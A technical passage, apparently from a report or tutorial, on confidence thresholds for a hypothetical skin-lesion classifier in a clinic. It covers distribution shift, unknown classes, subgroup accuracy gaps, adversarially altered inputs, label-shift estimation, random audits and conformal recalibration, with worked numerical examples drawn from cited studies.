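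The paper suggests that a single threshold on the maximum probability fails to transfer between tasks because they have very different numbers of options. Under softmax, if the winning option is 3 logits ahead of every rival, MSP is 0.95 with two options and 0.69 with ten. A threshold of 0.8 would accept the first answer and reject the second, whatever their actual chances of being right. The clinic could have a similar problem if a vendor update added diagnoses to the classifier's list.

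*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* applied thresholds from ordinary calibration data to images made of random pixels, all of which an ideal rule would reject. The best of 16 methods, an ensemble of ten networks, still accepted 22% of them on average over 20 image datasets. It accepted 15% with a threshold set for 70% coverage and 46% with one set for 99%. On one of the datasets, most methods accepted nearly all the random images. These images are an extreme example of inputs from unknown classes and would not occur in a clinic, but the result shows that strange inputs do not reliably get low scores.

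*Available Guardrails* (2026) used CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, to test how a rule certified on old data performs when the data change. Out-of-scope requests, which the assistant cannot handle, made up 6.25% of the data used to certify the rule. When their share rose to 30%, only 75.3% of the requests that the rule accepted got the right answer. Reweighting the old data to match the new proportions largely fixed this, but the resulting rule accepted considerably fewer requests.

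It also tested a change in which the requests had the same distribution as before but the correct outcomes differed. The scores therefore had the same distribution too, so coverage could not have revealed the change. This is a pure example of case B. At a shift severity of 5%, choosing a new threshold with fresh labels raised the share of right answers to 91.3%, but only by cutting coverage roughly in half. At a severity of 10%, the recalibrated rule rejected every request.

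## High-confidence errors on unknown classes, neglected subgroups and altered inputs

Some wrong predictions have confidence scores above any threshold the clinic could reasonably set. This can happen when the photograph shows a disease missing from the classifier's list, when it comes from a group of patients on whom the classifier is often confidently wrong, or when someone has altered it to raise the score. Raising the threshold does not always help, and sometimes it makes these errors a larger share of the accepted predictions.

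### Unknown classes

Suppose that 10% of next year's photographs show unlisted diseases, and half of those fall in the high-confidence band of the earlier three-band example. Out of 1,000 photographs, the rule accepts 540 of the 900 that show a listed disease, about 11 of them wrongly diagnosed. It also accepts 50 of the 100 that show an unlisted disease, and all 50 diagnoses are wrong. Coverage is 59%, almost the same as before, but selective risk has risen from 2% to about 10%. To keep the risk below 5%, the rule could accept no more than 17 of the 100 photographs that show an unlisted disease.

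Softmax probabilities sum to 1 over the listed classes, so the classifier cannot give all of them a low probability. They also depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of (1, −3, −3, −3, −3) might reflect weak evidence for melanoma and strong evidence against the other four diagnoses, but they give the same MSP, 0.93, as logits of (9, 5, 5, 5, 5). At best, MSP is the probability that the diagnosis is right if the disease is on the list. If there is a 30% chance that the disease is not listed, an MSP of 0.93 means a 65% chance that the diagnosis is right.

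Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

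$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, the lead of the top class over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and MSP approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction $x$, provided that no two classes have the same $v_k$ within a region. Temperature scaling does not prevent it, because a lead that grows without limit still does so after division by a fixed number. The logit margin is itself this lead, so it grows too.

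Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, but Hein and colleagues still found high confidence on unfamiliar images. A network they trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. A threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers, 72% of CIFAR-100 images and 82% of images made of smoothed noise.

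They also tried a defence that trains the network to give low confidence on noise images and on the nearby images where its confidence is highest. Average confidence on house numbers fell to 0.26, but on CIFAR-100, whose images look more like those of CIFAR-10, it stayed at 0.76. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds a class to the network and proves that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. Only the vendor could apply either defence. Neither result is very reassuring about unlisted skin diseases, which look far more like the listed ones than house numbers do.

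### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and rejecting errors

The clinic might use a detector that rejects photographs unlike the classifier's training photographs. Suppose the detector is perfect and replaces the confidence threshold. It rejects all 100 photographs of unlisted diseases and accepts the other 900, but the classifier misdiagnoses 92 of these familiar photographs, so selective risk is again about 10%. A detector can also reject unfamiliar photographs that the classifier gets right, such as an easily recognised melanoma taken with a new camera. Using both the perfect detector and the confidence threshold would bring the risk back to 2%, at 54% coverage.

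Some detectors of unknown classes improve on detection tests in ways that harm rejection. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that a rejection rule should accept correct predictions and reject both misclassified images and images of unknown classes. A detection test instead rewards accepting every image of a known class, even if it is misclassified. A detector can therefore do better on the test by giving misclassified images higher scores, which makes a rejection rule more likely to accept them.

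Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes, where it had a 19% error rate, and tested it with nine sets of images from unknown classes. For each score, they set the threshold to accept 95% of the correct predictions. The table shows the percentage of the other images that also passed, so lower is better. ViM combines energy with a "residual", which measures how much of an image's internal features lies outside the directions in which the training features mostly vary.

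| Score | Misclassified images | Unknown classes, average of nine sets | Unknown classes similar to known ones | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52 | 43 | 60 | 57 |
| Energy | 70 | 35 | 69 | 29 |
| ViM | 78 | 38 | 80 | 0.3 |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 52 | 35 | 60 | 11 |

Energy and ViM accepted fewer images of unknown classes on average than MSP did, but many more misclassified images of known classes. ViM rejected nearly all the noise but accepted 80% of the images from similar classes, which most resemble the clinic's unlisted diseases.

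Liang and colleagues found the same conflict with EVA, a large ImageNet classifier that is right 89% of the time. ViM was better than the logit margin at telling known classes from unknown ones, with an AUROC of 0.944 compared with 0.765. Yet rejecting more images by logit margin lowered the selective risk, while rejecting more by ViM raised it.

SIRC, the method in the last row, is Xia and Bouganis's attempt to use both kinds of signal. With MSP as the main score and a second score $S_2$ that is lower for unfamiliar inputs, it computes

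$$C = -(1 - \text{MSP})\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right).$$

The first bracket measures the classifier's uncertainty, and the second multiplies it when the input looks unfamiliar. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ to three standard deviations below the average of $S_2$ on known classes and $b$ to one divided by that standard deviation, so tuning needs no examples of unknown classes. For a photograph with an average $S_2$, the multiplier is 1.05 and the ranking is nearly the same as with MSP alone. At five standard deviations below the average, the multiplier is 8.4, so a photograph with an MSP of 0.97 ranks the same as one with an average $S_2$ and an MSP of 0.76.

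SIRC has little effect when the MSP is very close to 1, because the doubt it multiplies is then close to zero. If the same unfamiliar photograph had an MSP of 0.9999, it would rank level with an ordinary one at 0.9992 and would probably still pass. For the similar classes in the table, SIRC accepted 60% of the images, the same as MSP. Both versions of $S_2$ that Xia and Bouganis tested use internal features, which the clinic's interface does not return. The clinic could try the distance to its archive in a separate embedding as $S_2$, but their experiments did not cover this.

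The appropriate weight for the second signal depends on how common inputs from unknown classes are and on the penalty for accepting them. Xia and Bouganis found that the relative performance of the methods changed with both. The clinic can set the penalty but cannot control how many patients arrive with an unlisted disease.

### Corrupted images, unknown classes and new locations

Liang and colleagues tested scores on mixtures of ordinary images, corrupted images and images of unknown classes. The table shows their results for EVA. The first four numeric columns give the average selective risk, in percent, up to 10% coverage (the AURC over that range divided by 0.1). The last column gives the average over all coverages. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to stored examples in logit space.

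| Score | ImageNet | With corrupted images | With unknown classes | With both | With unknown classes, all coverages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 | 11.7 |
| MSP | 3.20 | 4.52 | 13.1 | 5.21 | 12.6 |
| SIRC | 2.23 | 3.71 | 15.8 | 4.61 | 13.7 |
| Energy | 8.13 | 12.8 | 27.3 | 14.1 | 18.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 10.8 |
| ViM | 5.48 | 5.31 | 5.83 | 5.35 | 13.4 |

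About a quarter of the images in the "unknown classes" column belong to unknown classes. The figures for the full mixture are mostly lower because it contains 950,000 corrupted images, which reduce the share of images from unknown classes to under 2%.

With unknown classes present, selective risk under MSP rose sharply as coverage approached zero, almost reaching the error rate without rejection. A clinic that responded to unlisted diseases by raising an MSP threshold could have increased its error rate. Average risk under the margin was only about 1% in the same range.

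MSP did badly even without unknown classes. On ordinary ImageNet images, its average risk up to 10% coverage was twenty times the margin's, so EVA seems to be another network with a poor default score, like EfficientNet-V2-XL. Liang and colleagues did not include a tuned temperature or the $p$-norm, either of which might have closed much of the gap. SIRC scales $1 - \text{MSP}$, so it probably had the same weakness. Xia and Bouganis had tested it on networks whose MSP ranked errors well.

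The margin's advantage also shrinks at higher coverage. Over all coverages with unknown classes, the nearest-neighbour score did best on EVA, but Liang and colleagues used two neighbours because that number had worked best in their tests, which biases the result in its favour. When they repeated the comparison on three other ImageNet networks, the margin again beat MSP up to 10% coverage, with average risks of 0.58% against 5.86% on ConvNext, 0.59% against 7.44% on ResNext and 1.30% against 2.54% on VOLO. Over all coverages, MSP was slightly better on ConvNext and VOLO, and the two were almost equal on ResNext.

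Liang and colleagues explain the margin's robustness with an artificial example of four overlapping clusters of points, one for each class. The margin first rejects points near a boundary between two classes, while MSP first rejects points near the centre, where all four classes meet. Moderate noise pushes some points just across a boundary, and the margin rejects many of the resulting errors. When the noise is strong enough to mix the clusters thoroughly, the margin loses its advantage at high coverage. For unknown classes, they argue only that an image from an unlisted class should not produce one logit clearly higher than the rest. A disease that closely resembles only one listed diagnosis could still do so.

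The other two datasets contain natural changes but no unknown classes. iWildCam consists of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, some at locations absent from the training data. With the Amazon dataset, a language model predicts star ratings from reviews, some by new users. The table gives the average selective risk in percent when the test data include both familiar and new sources.

| Score | iWildCam, up to 10% coverage | Up to 50% | All | Amazon, up to 10% coverage | Up to 50% | All |
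|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 1.84 | 3.21 | 10.0 | 1.83 | 6.91 | 14.2 |
| MSP | 1.38 | 3.61 | 10.1 | 1.88 | 6.70 | 14.0 |
| Negative entropy | 1.34 | 3.94 | 10.6 | 1.89 | 6.61 | 13.8 |
| Maximum logit | 25.5 | 24.8 | 27.9 | 1.98 | 6.88 | 14.4 |
| Energy | 36.1 | 33.2 | 34.4 | 1.98 | 6.88 | 14.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.16 | 5.10 | 10.7 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 20.1 |

On iWildCam, MSP did better than the margin at low coverage, then worse up to 50% coverage. Energy and the maximum logit failed badly there. On the reviews, MSP and the margin were close throughout, and the nearest-neighbour score had the highest risk of these scores, although it had done very well on EVA with unknown classes.

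No score was best in every comparison. The margin is a sensible alternative to MSP because it was sometimes far better and never much worse, but a clinic should still compare the two on its own photographs. These comparisons of scores on unknown classes cover only four ImageNet networks and one set of unknown images. A clinic also can't use the figures to work out how many unlisted diseases would pass a threshold it had set on listed ones.

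### Subgroups

Abstention can widen the accuracy gap between groups of patients even when the data have not changed. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested five datasets on which networks tend to learn a shortcut in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In one, the task is to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may be untreated and most need the diagnosis.

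Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by correct label and by whether the shortcut was present, then ranked the predictions by MSP. Overall accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often did not benefit:

- On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, that group was blond men, who make up 0.9% of the training images. Their accuracy fell as the rule rejected more predictions.
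- On the X-rays, on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds and on a set of online comments, accuracy in the worst group rose at some coverages and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate, halving coverage raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75%. The second-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

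The explanation lies in how the scores are distributed within each group. Take a confidence score that is zero when the classifier is completely unsure, and put a minus sign in front of it whenever the prediction is wrong. A threshold $t$ then rejects every prediction whose signed score $s$ lies between $-t$ and $t$, and the accuracy of the rest is

$$\text{accuracy}(t) = \frac{P(s \ge t)}{P(s \ge t) + P(s \le -t)}.$$

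The table shows three invented groups whose signed scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and different centres.

| Centre of the curve | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at $t = 1$ | Coverage at $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The threshold raises accuracy by twelve points in the first group and by eight in the second. In the third, most of the confident predictions are wrong, so rejecting uncertain predictions lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more and falls steadily if it starts lower. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy started below 50%. But real distributions can be lopsided. On the bird photographs and the X-rays, the worst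 group's accuracy started above 50% but eventually fell, and its scores had a longer tail of confident errors.

If the first group makes up 95% of the patients and the third group 5%, the same threshold raises overall accuracy from 82% to 94%. A clinic that checked only overall accuracy would miss the drop in the third group. Overall, the threshold accepts 59% of the correct predictions and 18% of the wrong ones, but in the third group it accepts 26% of the correct predictions and 38% of the wrong ones. If it had accepted the overall shares in both groups, accuracy in the third group would have risen to 68% instead of falling to 32%. Jones and colleagues made this comparison on the real datasets and found that the actual rules did substantially worse for the worst group than rules that accepted the same shares in every group.

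Entropy or the logit margin would not have helped on the four two-class datasets, where these scores rank predictions exactly as MSP does. Jones and colleagues saw similar trends with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much its prediction varies. The size of the effect on X-rays may be less typical, because they selected the training images so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of cases.

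The 2024 benchmark of selective methods and the study of digestive-tract images, both described earlier, found related gaps between classes rather than between patient groups.

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained the network to reduce its loss on the worst group instead of its average loss. Accuracy in the worst group then rose as coverage fell, at close to the rate they would expect if the rule treated all groups alike. This remedy requires retraining and a group label for every training example, so the clinic would have to ask the vendor to do it.

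The clinic may have information that the classifier lacks, such as a patient's age or skin type, and can use it to measure selective risk by group and set a separate threshold for each. This works when a group's errors mostly have lower scores than its correct predictions. When the group's confident predictions are mostly wrong, a higher threshold increases its selective risk, and the safest choice is to send every photograph from that group to the dermatologist. These patients may then wait longer for a diagnosis. Jones and colleagues leave open how to weigh unequal coverage against unequal accuracy.

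### Altered inputs

The clinic cannot use its calibration photographs to learn how the rule will perform on inputs designed to defeat it. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), Galil and El-Yaniv showed that small changes to images can make a network more confident in its wrong predictions than in its correct ones, without changing any predicted label. The changes worked even without access to the target network, and they disrupted MSP, network ensembles and SelectiveNet.

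The three-band example shows how much damage this could do. The classifier gets 102 of every 1,000 photographs wrong, and the rule accepts 600. In the worst case, all 102 errors end up in the accepted group, replacing correct diagnoses. Accuracy at full coverage is still 90% and coverage is still 60%, but selective risk rises from 2% to 17%. The certified bounds described earlier do not cover this case.

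Changes that do alter the predicted label can also produce high confidence. Hein and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on images altered to mislead it. Its average confidence was almost exactly 1, and virtually all of the images passed a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ones. The defence that trains on noise reduced the share that passed to 59%, but 98% still passed when a CIFAR-100 network used the same defence. Hein and colleagues wrote in 2018 that adversarial training, which trains the network on altered examples, was the only defence they knew of that later attacks had not broken, apart from methods with provable guarantees, which worked reasonably well only for small networks. Adversarial training again requires control over training.

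An organisation that cannot retrain its classifier can still make attacks harder by hiding the confidence scores from outsiders, limiting repeated submissions of similar inputs and comparing the classifier's answers with those of a second, differently built model. None of these measures caps the error rate under attack. Hiding the scores is a weak defence if attackers don't need access to the network, and the results on ensembles suggest that adding models may not help much either.

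The risk from altered inputs depends on who supplies them. A clinic that takes its own photographs gives outsiders little opportunity to alter them. An insurer that accepts photographs uploaded by claimants should not approve an expensive claim on a high confidence score alone, because the claimant has the opportunity and a reason to manipulate the score.

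## Monitoring the rule and repairing it without retraining

Photographs that the clinic's rule accepts usually get no second opinion, so a failure among them can last for months. Some changes show up within days in records that need no labels. To catch the rest, the dermatologist has to review some of the predictions that the rule has accepted.

### Checks that need no labels

The classifier produces a score and a predicted diagnosis for every photograph, so the clinic can track coverage, the distribution of scores and the share of each predicted class. If true coverage is still 60%, the rule should accept between 57% and 63% of the next 1,000 photographs about 95% of the time. It also helps to compare the whole distribution of scores, because scores on either side of the threshold can move while coverage stays at 60%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative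 distributions. If the distribution hasn't changed, the gap between 1,000 old scores and 1,000 new ones will exceed about 6 percentage points only 5% of the time. A clinic that runs the test every week at that 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year.

Predicted class frequencies can also reveal how the true class proportions have changed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, work this out for class-proportion shift, which they call label shift. Suppose that 20% of the calibration lesions were melanomas, and that the classifier flagged 80% of the melanomas and 10% of the harmless lesions as melanoma. It therefore flagged 24% of all the photographs. This month it flags only 17%. If both kinds of lesion look the same as before, the rates of 80% and 10% still hold, and the new share of melanomas $q$ must satisfy

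$$0.8\,q + 0.1\,(1-q) = 0.17,$$

which gives $q = 0.10$. Melanomas have become half as common.

With more classes, there is one such equation for each predicted class. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of calibration photographs that the classifier labels $i$ and whose true class is $j$ (the confusion matrix), and let $\mu_i$ be the share of new photographs that it labels $i$. Then

$$\mu_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\, w_j,$$

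where $w_j$ is the new proportion of class $j$ divided by the old one. Solving for the weights gives 0.5 for melanoma and 1.125 for harmless lesions in the example.

Black-box shift estimation, as this method is called, needs only predicted labels and works even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated. But the calibration set must contain every class that occurs in the new data, and the matrix must be invertible. With two classes, that means the two flagging rates must differ. The closer they are, the noisier the estimate. With 500 new photographs, the standard error of $q$ is about 2.4 percentage points in the example, ignoring any error in the flagging rates. If the classifier flagged 50% of melanomas and 40% of harmless lesions, the standard error would be about 22 points.

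Just to detect a shift, Lipton and colleagues compare the old and new predictions with a two-sample test. On images of handwritten digits, this test detected changes in the proportions of digits better than a test on the images themselves, and nearly as well as a test that used the true labels.

The estimate is wrong if the lesions of each class look different from before. The table gives three explanations for 170 flagged photographs in 1,000. In the second row, the clinic sees fewer lesions of the kind the classifier flags, but each kind of prediction is wrong as often as before. In the third, a new camera makes many melanomas look harmless.

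| Explanation | Melanomas | Correctly flagged | Harmless lesions flagged | Melanomas missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas became rarer | 100 | 80 | 90 | 20 | 11% |
| The mix of lesions changed | 157 | 113 | 57 | 44 | 10% |
| The camera hides melanomas | 200 | 90 | 80 | 110 | 19% |

The error rate at calibration was 12%, so the classifier has become slightly more accurate in the first two cases and much less accurate in the third. Shift estimation would return the first case every time. A clinic that trusted this result would conclude that melanomas had become rarer, even when the classifier was missing more than half of them.

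Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that this problem is general. Labelled old data and unlabelled new data cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data unless an assumption about the shift establishes how inputs and labels are now related. They also give an example where any method that is right under covariate shift is wrong under class-proportion shift, and vice versa.

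Their own method, average thresholded confidence, assumes that the share of predictions scoring below a fixed cut-off keeps matching the error rate. It sets the cut-off so that this share equals the classifier's error rate on the calibration data, then measures the share of new predictions that fall below it. In the table of ten predictions at the start, three were wrong and three scored below 0.70, so 0.70 can serve as the cut-off. If 42% of next month's predictions score below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 42%. This cut-off is separate from the rejection threshold and does not identify individual errors. In the table, the mistake at 0.92 is above it and the correct prediction at 0.58 is below it, but the estimate is accurate as long as such cases cancel out.

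Garg and colleagues report estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, on benchmarks with corrupted images, newly collected images and new subpopulations. The method can still go wrong, as the three-band example shows. The calibration error rate there was 10.2%, so the cut-off falls inside the low-confidence band, with 68% of that band below it. In case A, the low-confidence band grows to 35% of all photographs. If scores within the band are spread as before, the estimate is 24%, but the true error rate is 18%. In case B, where the scores stay the same but accepted predictions get worse, the estimate stays at 10.2% while the true rate rises to 14.4%. The method also estimates the error rate over all predictions, but the clinic needs the rate for accepted predictions.

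### Random audits of accepted predictions

Each month, the clinic could draw 100 accepted photographs at random and have a dermatologist diagnose them without seeing the classifier's answer. Suppose selective risk should be 2%, and the clinic raises an alarm at six or more errors. If the true risk is still 2%, the clinic raises a false alarm in about 1.5% of audits. If the risk has risen to 9%, as in case B, it raises the alarm in about 90% of audits. The table compares this with a smaller and a larger audit.

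| Photographs audited | Alarm at | Chance of alarm if risk is 2% | If 5% | If 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 errors | 1.8% | 24% | 67% |
| 100 | 6 errors | 1.5% | 38% | 90% |
| 200 | 9 errors | 2.0% | 67% | over 99% |

A monthly audit of 100 photographs will probably miss a rise to 5% in any one month, but has about a three in four chance of detecting it within three months. If the rate doesn't change, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 17%. If the clinic receives 1,000 photographs a month and already refers 400, the audit adds a quarter to the dermatologist's workload.

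A single random sample gives little information about rare diagnoses. If one in twenty accepted diagnoses is melanoma, an audit of 100 contains about five, so the clinic should sample rare diagnoses separately.

The dermatologist's monthly labels for the 400 rejected photographs can't replace the audit. In case B, nobody could have detected the problem from those labels. The middle and low bands kept their error rates, so the classifier was wrong on 22.5% of the rejected photographs both before and after the camera changed.

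Researchers call this a selective-labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which labels exist only for accepted inputs, so the developer never observes the full distribution. Statistical corrections can sometimes make up for the missing labels. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) gives assumptions under which selectively labelled data from one population are enough to estimate a model's risk in another. But under a fixed threshold, accepted photographs have no chance of being labelled, so any correction would have to extrapolate to them from rejected ones. A random audit avoids this by giving every accepted photograph a known chance of being labelled.

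*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) builds random checks into the rule itself. The correct label arrives only after an abstention, as in the clinic. The procedure starts with a list of candidate rules and drops any rule found to make a mistake. When the remaining rules disagree about an input, it abstains with a small probability $p$ to get the label, and otherwise predicts. Over $T$ inputs, this adds at most about $pT$ abstentions, and the number of mistakes is at most of order $1/p$. Halving $p$ therefore doubles the limit on mistakes, and no procedure can make both abstentions and mistakes grow more slowly with $T$.

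The guarantee is about growth rates and is too loose to use as a limit. With 20 candidate rules, $p = 1\%$ and 95% confidence, the bound is about 120,000 mistakes, which is more than the clinic's 10,000 photographs. Gangrade and colleagues also measure excess abstention against a rule that never makes a mistake, whereas the clinic tolerates 2% errors. The clinic can still use the basic idea of referring a few photographs at random, however confident the classifier is.

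### Repairs that reuse the old labels

Rabanser and Papernot list two kinds of model adaptation among their remedies for shift, but both require access to the network. The clinic can change only the score, the threshold and the weight it gives to the labels it already has.

If only the class proportions have changed, the clinic can correct the classifier's probabilities with the weights from shift estimation:

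$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{w_y\, p(y \mid x)}{\sum_k w_k\, p(k \mid x)}.$$

A photograph with a melanoma probability of 0.60 under the old proportions gets $0.60 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ for melanoma and $0.40 \times 1.125 = 0.45$ for a harmless lesion. Dividing by their sum gives a melanoma probability of 0.40. The predicted diagnosis changes to a harmless lesion, and a clinic that prefers to keep the vendor's label would send this case to the dermatologist. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) notes that adding $\log w_y$ to each logit has the same effect on the predicted class. Its error bound includes a term for how far the original probabilities are from the true ones, so the correction relies on good calibration. When the new proportions are uncertain, the paper's method chooses weights that protect against the worst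 mix within a set distance of the expected one.

The old proportions in $w_y$ must be the ones for which the probabilities were correct. If the clinic calibrated the probabilities on its own photographs, it should use the proportions in that calibration set, not those in the vendor's training data.

The clinic also has to check the threshold under the new proportions. It can estimate the new selective risk by weighting the old calibration examples:

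$$\hat R(t) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\ne y_i]\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\ge t]}{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\ge t]}.$$

In the earlier comparison of a referral clinic with a screening service, melanomas fell from half of the accepted photographs to one in twenty, so the weights are 0.1 for melanomas and 1.9 for harmless lesions. The referral clinic's 100 missed melanomas and 50 false alarms then count as 10 and 95 errors out of 2,000, which gives the same 5.3% risk the screening service would have measured with its own labels. If the clinic also changes the scores or labels, it has to recompute them for the calibration examples before using the formula.

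Under covariate shift, the same formula works with a different weight for each photograph,

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ among new photographs}}{\text{density of } x \text{ among calibration photographs}}.$$

The clinic can estimate the weight by training a second classifier to tell new photographs from old ones. If that classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a photograph probability $d$ of being new, the photograph's weight is $d/(1-d)$. Because the classifier uses the photographs, it can detect some changes that don't affect the scores.

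One earlier example of case B had exactly this form. Rarer lesions, with an 11% error rate, grew from 10% of the accepted photographs to 80%, and common lesions with a 1% error rate made up the rest. With 1,000 accepted calibration photographs, the weights are 0.22 for the 900 common lesions and 8 for the 100 rarer ones. The weighted risk comes out at the correct 9%, but nearly all of it rests on 11 errors among the rarer lesions, and one more error there would have added 0.8 points. The effective sample size,

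$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

is 155. For this purpose, the 1,000 old labels are worth roughly as much as 155 new ones.

Aldirawi and colleagues warn that large weights require larger calibration samples, and that truncating the weights reduces variability but usually introduces bias. In the example, capping the weights at 4 would raise the effective sample size to 219 but lower the estimated risk to 7.7%, below the true 9%. If the new camera produces photographs unlike any in the calibration set, no calibration photographs can be weighted to represent them. The formula still gives an estimate, but it covers only the new photographs that resemble old ones.

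Formal guarantees for weighted selective risk are recent and limited. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) guarantees risk control under covariate shift at any sample size when the weights are known. A clinic would have only estimated weights, and with those the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) claims no robustness to shift and uses ImageNetV2 only as a stress test. The exact binomial bounds described earlier do not apply to weighted errors.

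### Resetting the threshold on fresh labels

Old labels don't help once the chance of error for the same photograph has changed. The clinic then needs labels from its new population, including labels for photographs that the current rule accepts.

The clinic's routine records already contain much of what it needs to choose a new threshold. In a month with 600 accepted photographs, 100 of them audited, and 400 rejected ones, each audited photograph represents six accepted ones and each rejected photograph represents only itself. These weights let the clinic estimate the whole risk-coverage curve on the new data and consider both looser and stricter thresholds. To certify a threshold, it is simpler to label a plain random sample of all new photographs, because the binomial bounds then apply as before. That sample should not include the audit that raised the alarm, since its many errors are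 the reason the clinic is acting.

A new threshold fully repairs a shift that raised or lowered all the scores without changing their order. It cannot repair case B, as fresh labels will show. A clinic with two cameras might set a separate threshold for each. However, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reviews such methods and notes that guarantees for separate subsets become uninformative when a subset contains few examples.

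### Refitting the error predictor

When the old score no longer ranks errors well, the clinic can use its fresh labels to train a new error predictor. Zhang and colleagues recommend first adapting the classifier's outputs to the new data, often just by adjusting the logits for the new class proportions, and then fitting a second model to predict how well the adapted outputs perform. The order matters because the adaptation can make the confidence scores less reliable.

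*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) combines an error predictor with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels for each input and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The literature calls this rate "coverage", but it is not the share of predictions accepted.

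Their method splits the fresh labelled examples into two parts. It uses the first part to train an "audit model", which predicts the old classifier's errors. The audit model's inputs can include the photograph's features, the MSP, the logit margin and the distance from the training data. When there are two classes, its output replaces the classifier's probabilities. For example, if the classifier predicts melanoma and the audit model gives that prediction a 0.7 chance of being right, the new probabilities are 0.7 for melanoma and 0.3 for harmless. The method uses the second part of the data to determine how large the label sets must be to reach 90%. Another version also guarantees the 90% rate separately for predictions above and below several levels of the audit score.

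The method makes no assumption about how the data changed, but it assumes that the fresh labelled examples and the future ones come from the same new population. A second change would therefore invalidate the guarantee. Extending the method to shifts that continue over time remains future work.

The main experiments used artificial data with five classes and tissue images from Camelyon17. The shift affected 10% of the new data, which for the tissue images meant that 10% came from a different hospital. The labelled samples ranged from 200 to 5,000 examples for the artificial data and from 200 to 2,000 for the tissue images. Every method reached 90% overall, but ordinary conformal prediction and temperature scaling fell well short of 90% on the inputs where the old classifier was least reliable. Retraining the classifier on the fresh labels helped on the artificial data but produced much larger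 prediction sets. The audit model improved the results on unreliable inputs while keeping the prediction sets fairly small. The researchers name the quality of the audit model as the main limitation, since it is hard to train a good one on half of a small labelled sample.

The guarantee does not limit selective risk. Suppose the clinic accepts a diagnosis only when the set contains a single label. Out of 1,000 photographs, 500 might have single-label sets, 100 of them wrong, while the larger sets always contain the right diagnosis. The sets then contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, but 20% of the accepted diagnoses are wrong. To limit selective risk, the clinic could instead use the audit model's output as its confidence score and certify a threshold on the second part of the data with the binomial bounds.

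### Updating the threshold after every case

Some methods adjust continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make the next label set larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success. With a target miss rate $\alpha$, the update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and a lower $\alpha_t$ gives a larger set. At a target of 10% and their step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss.

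However the data change, the miss rate over $T$ cases differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma\, T}.$$

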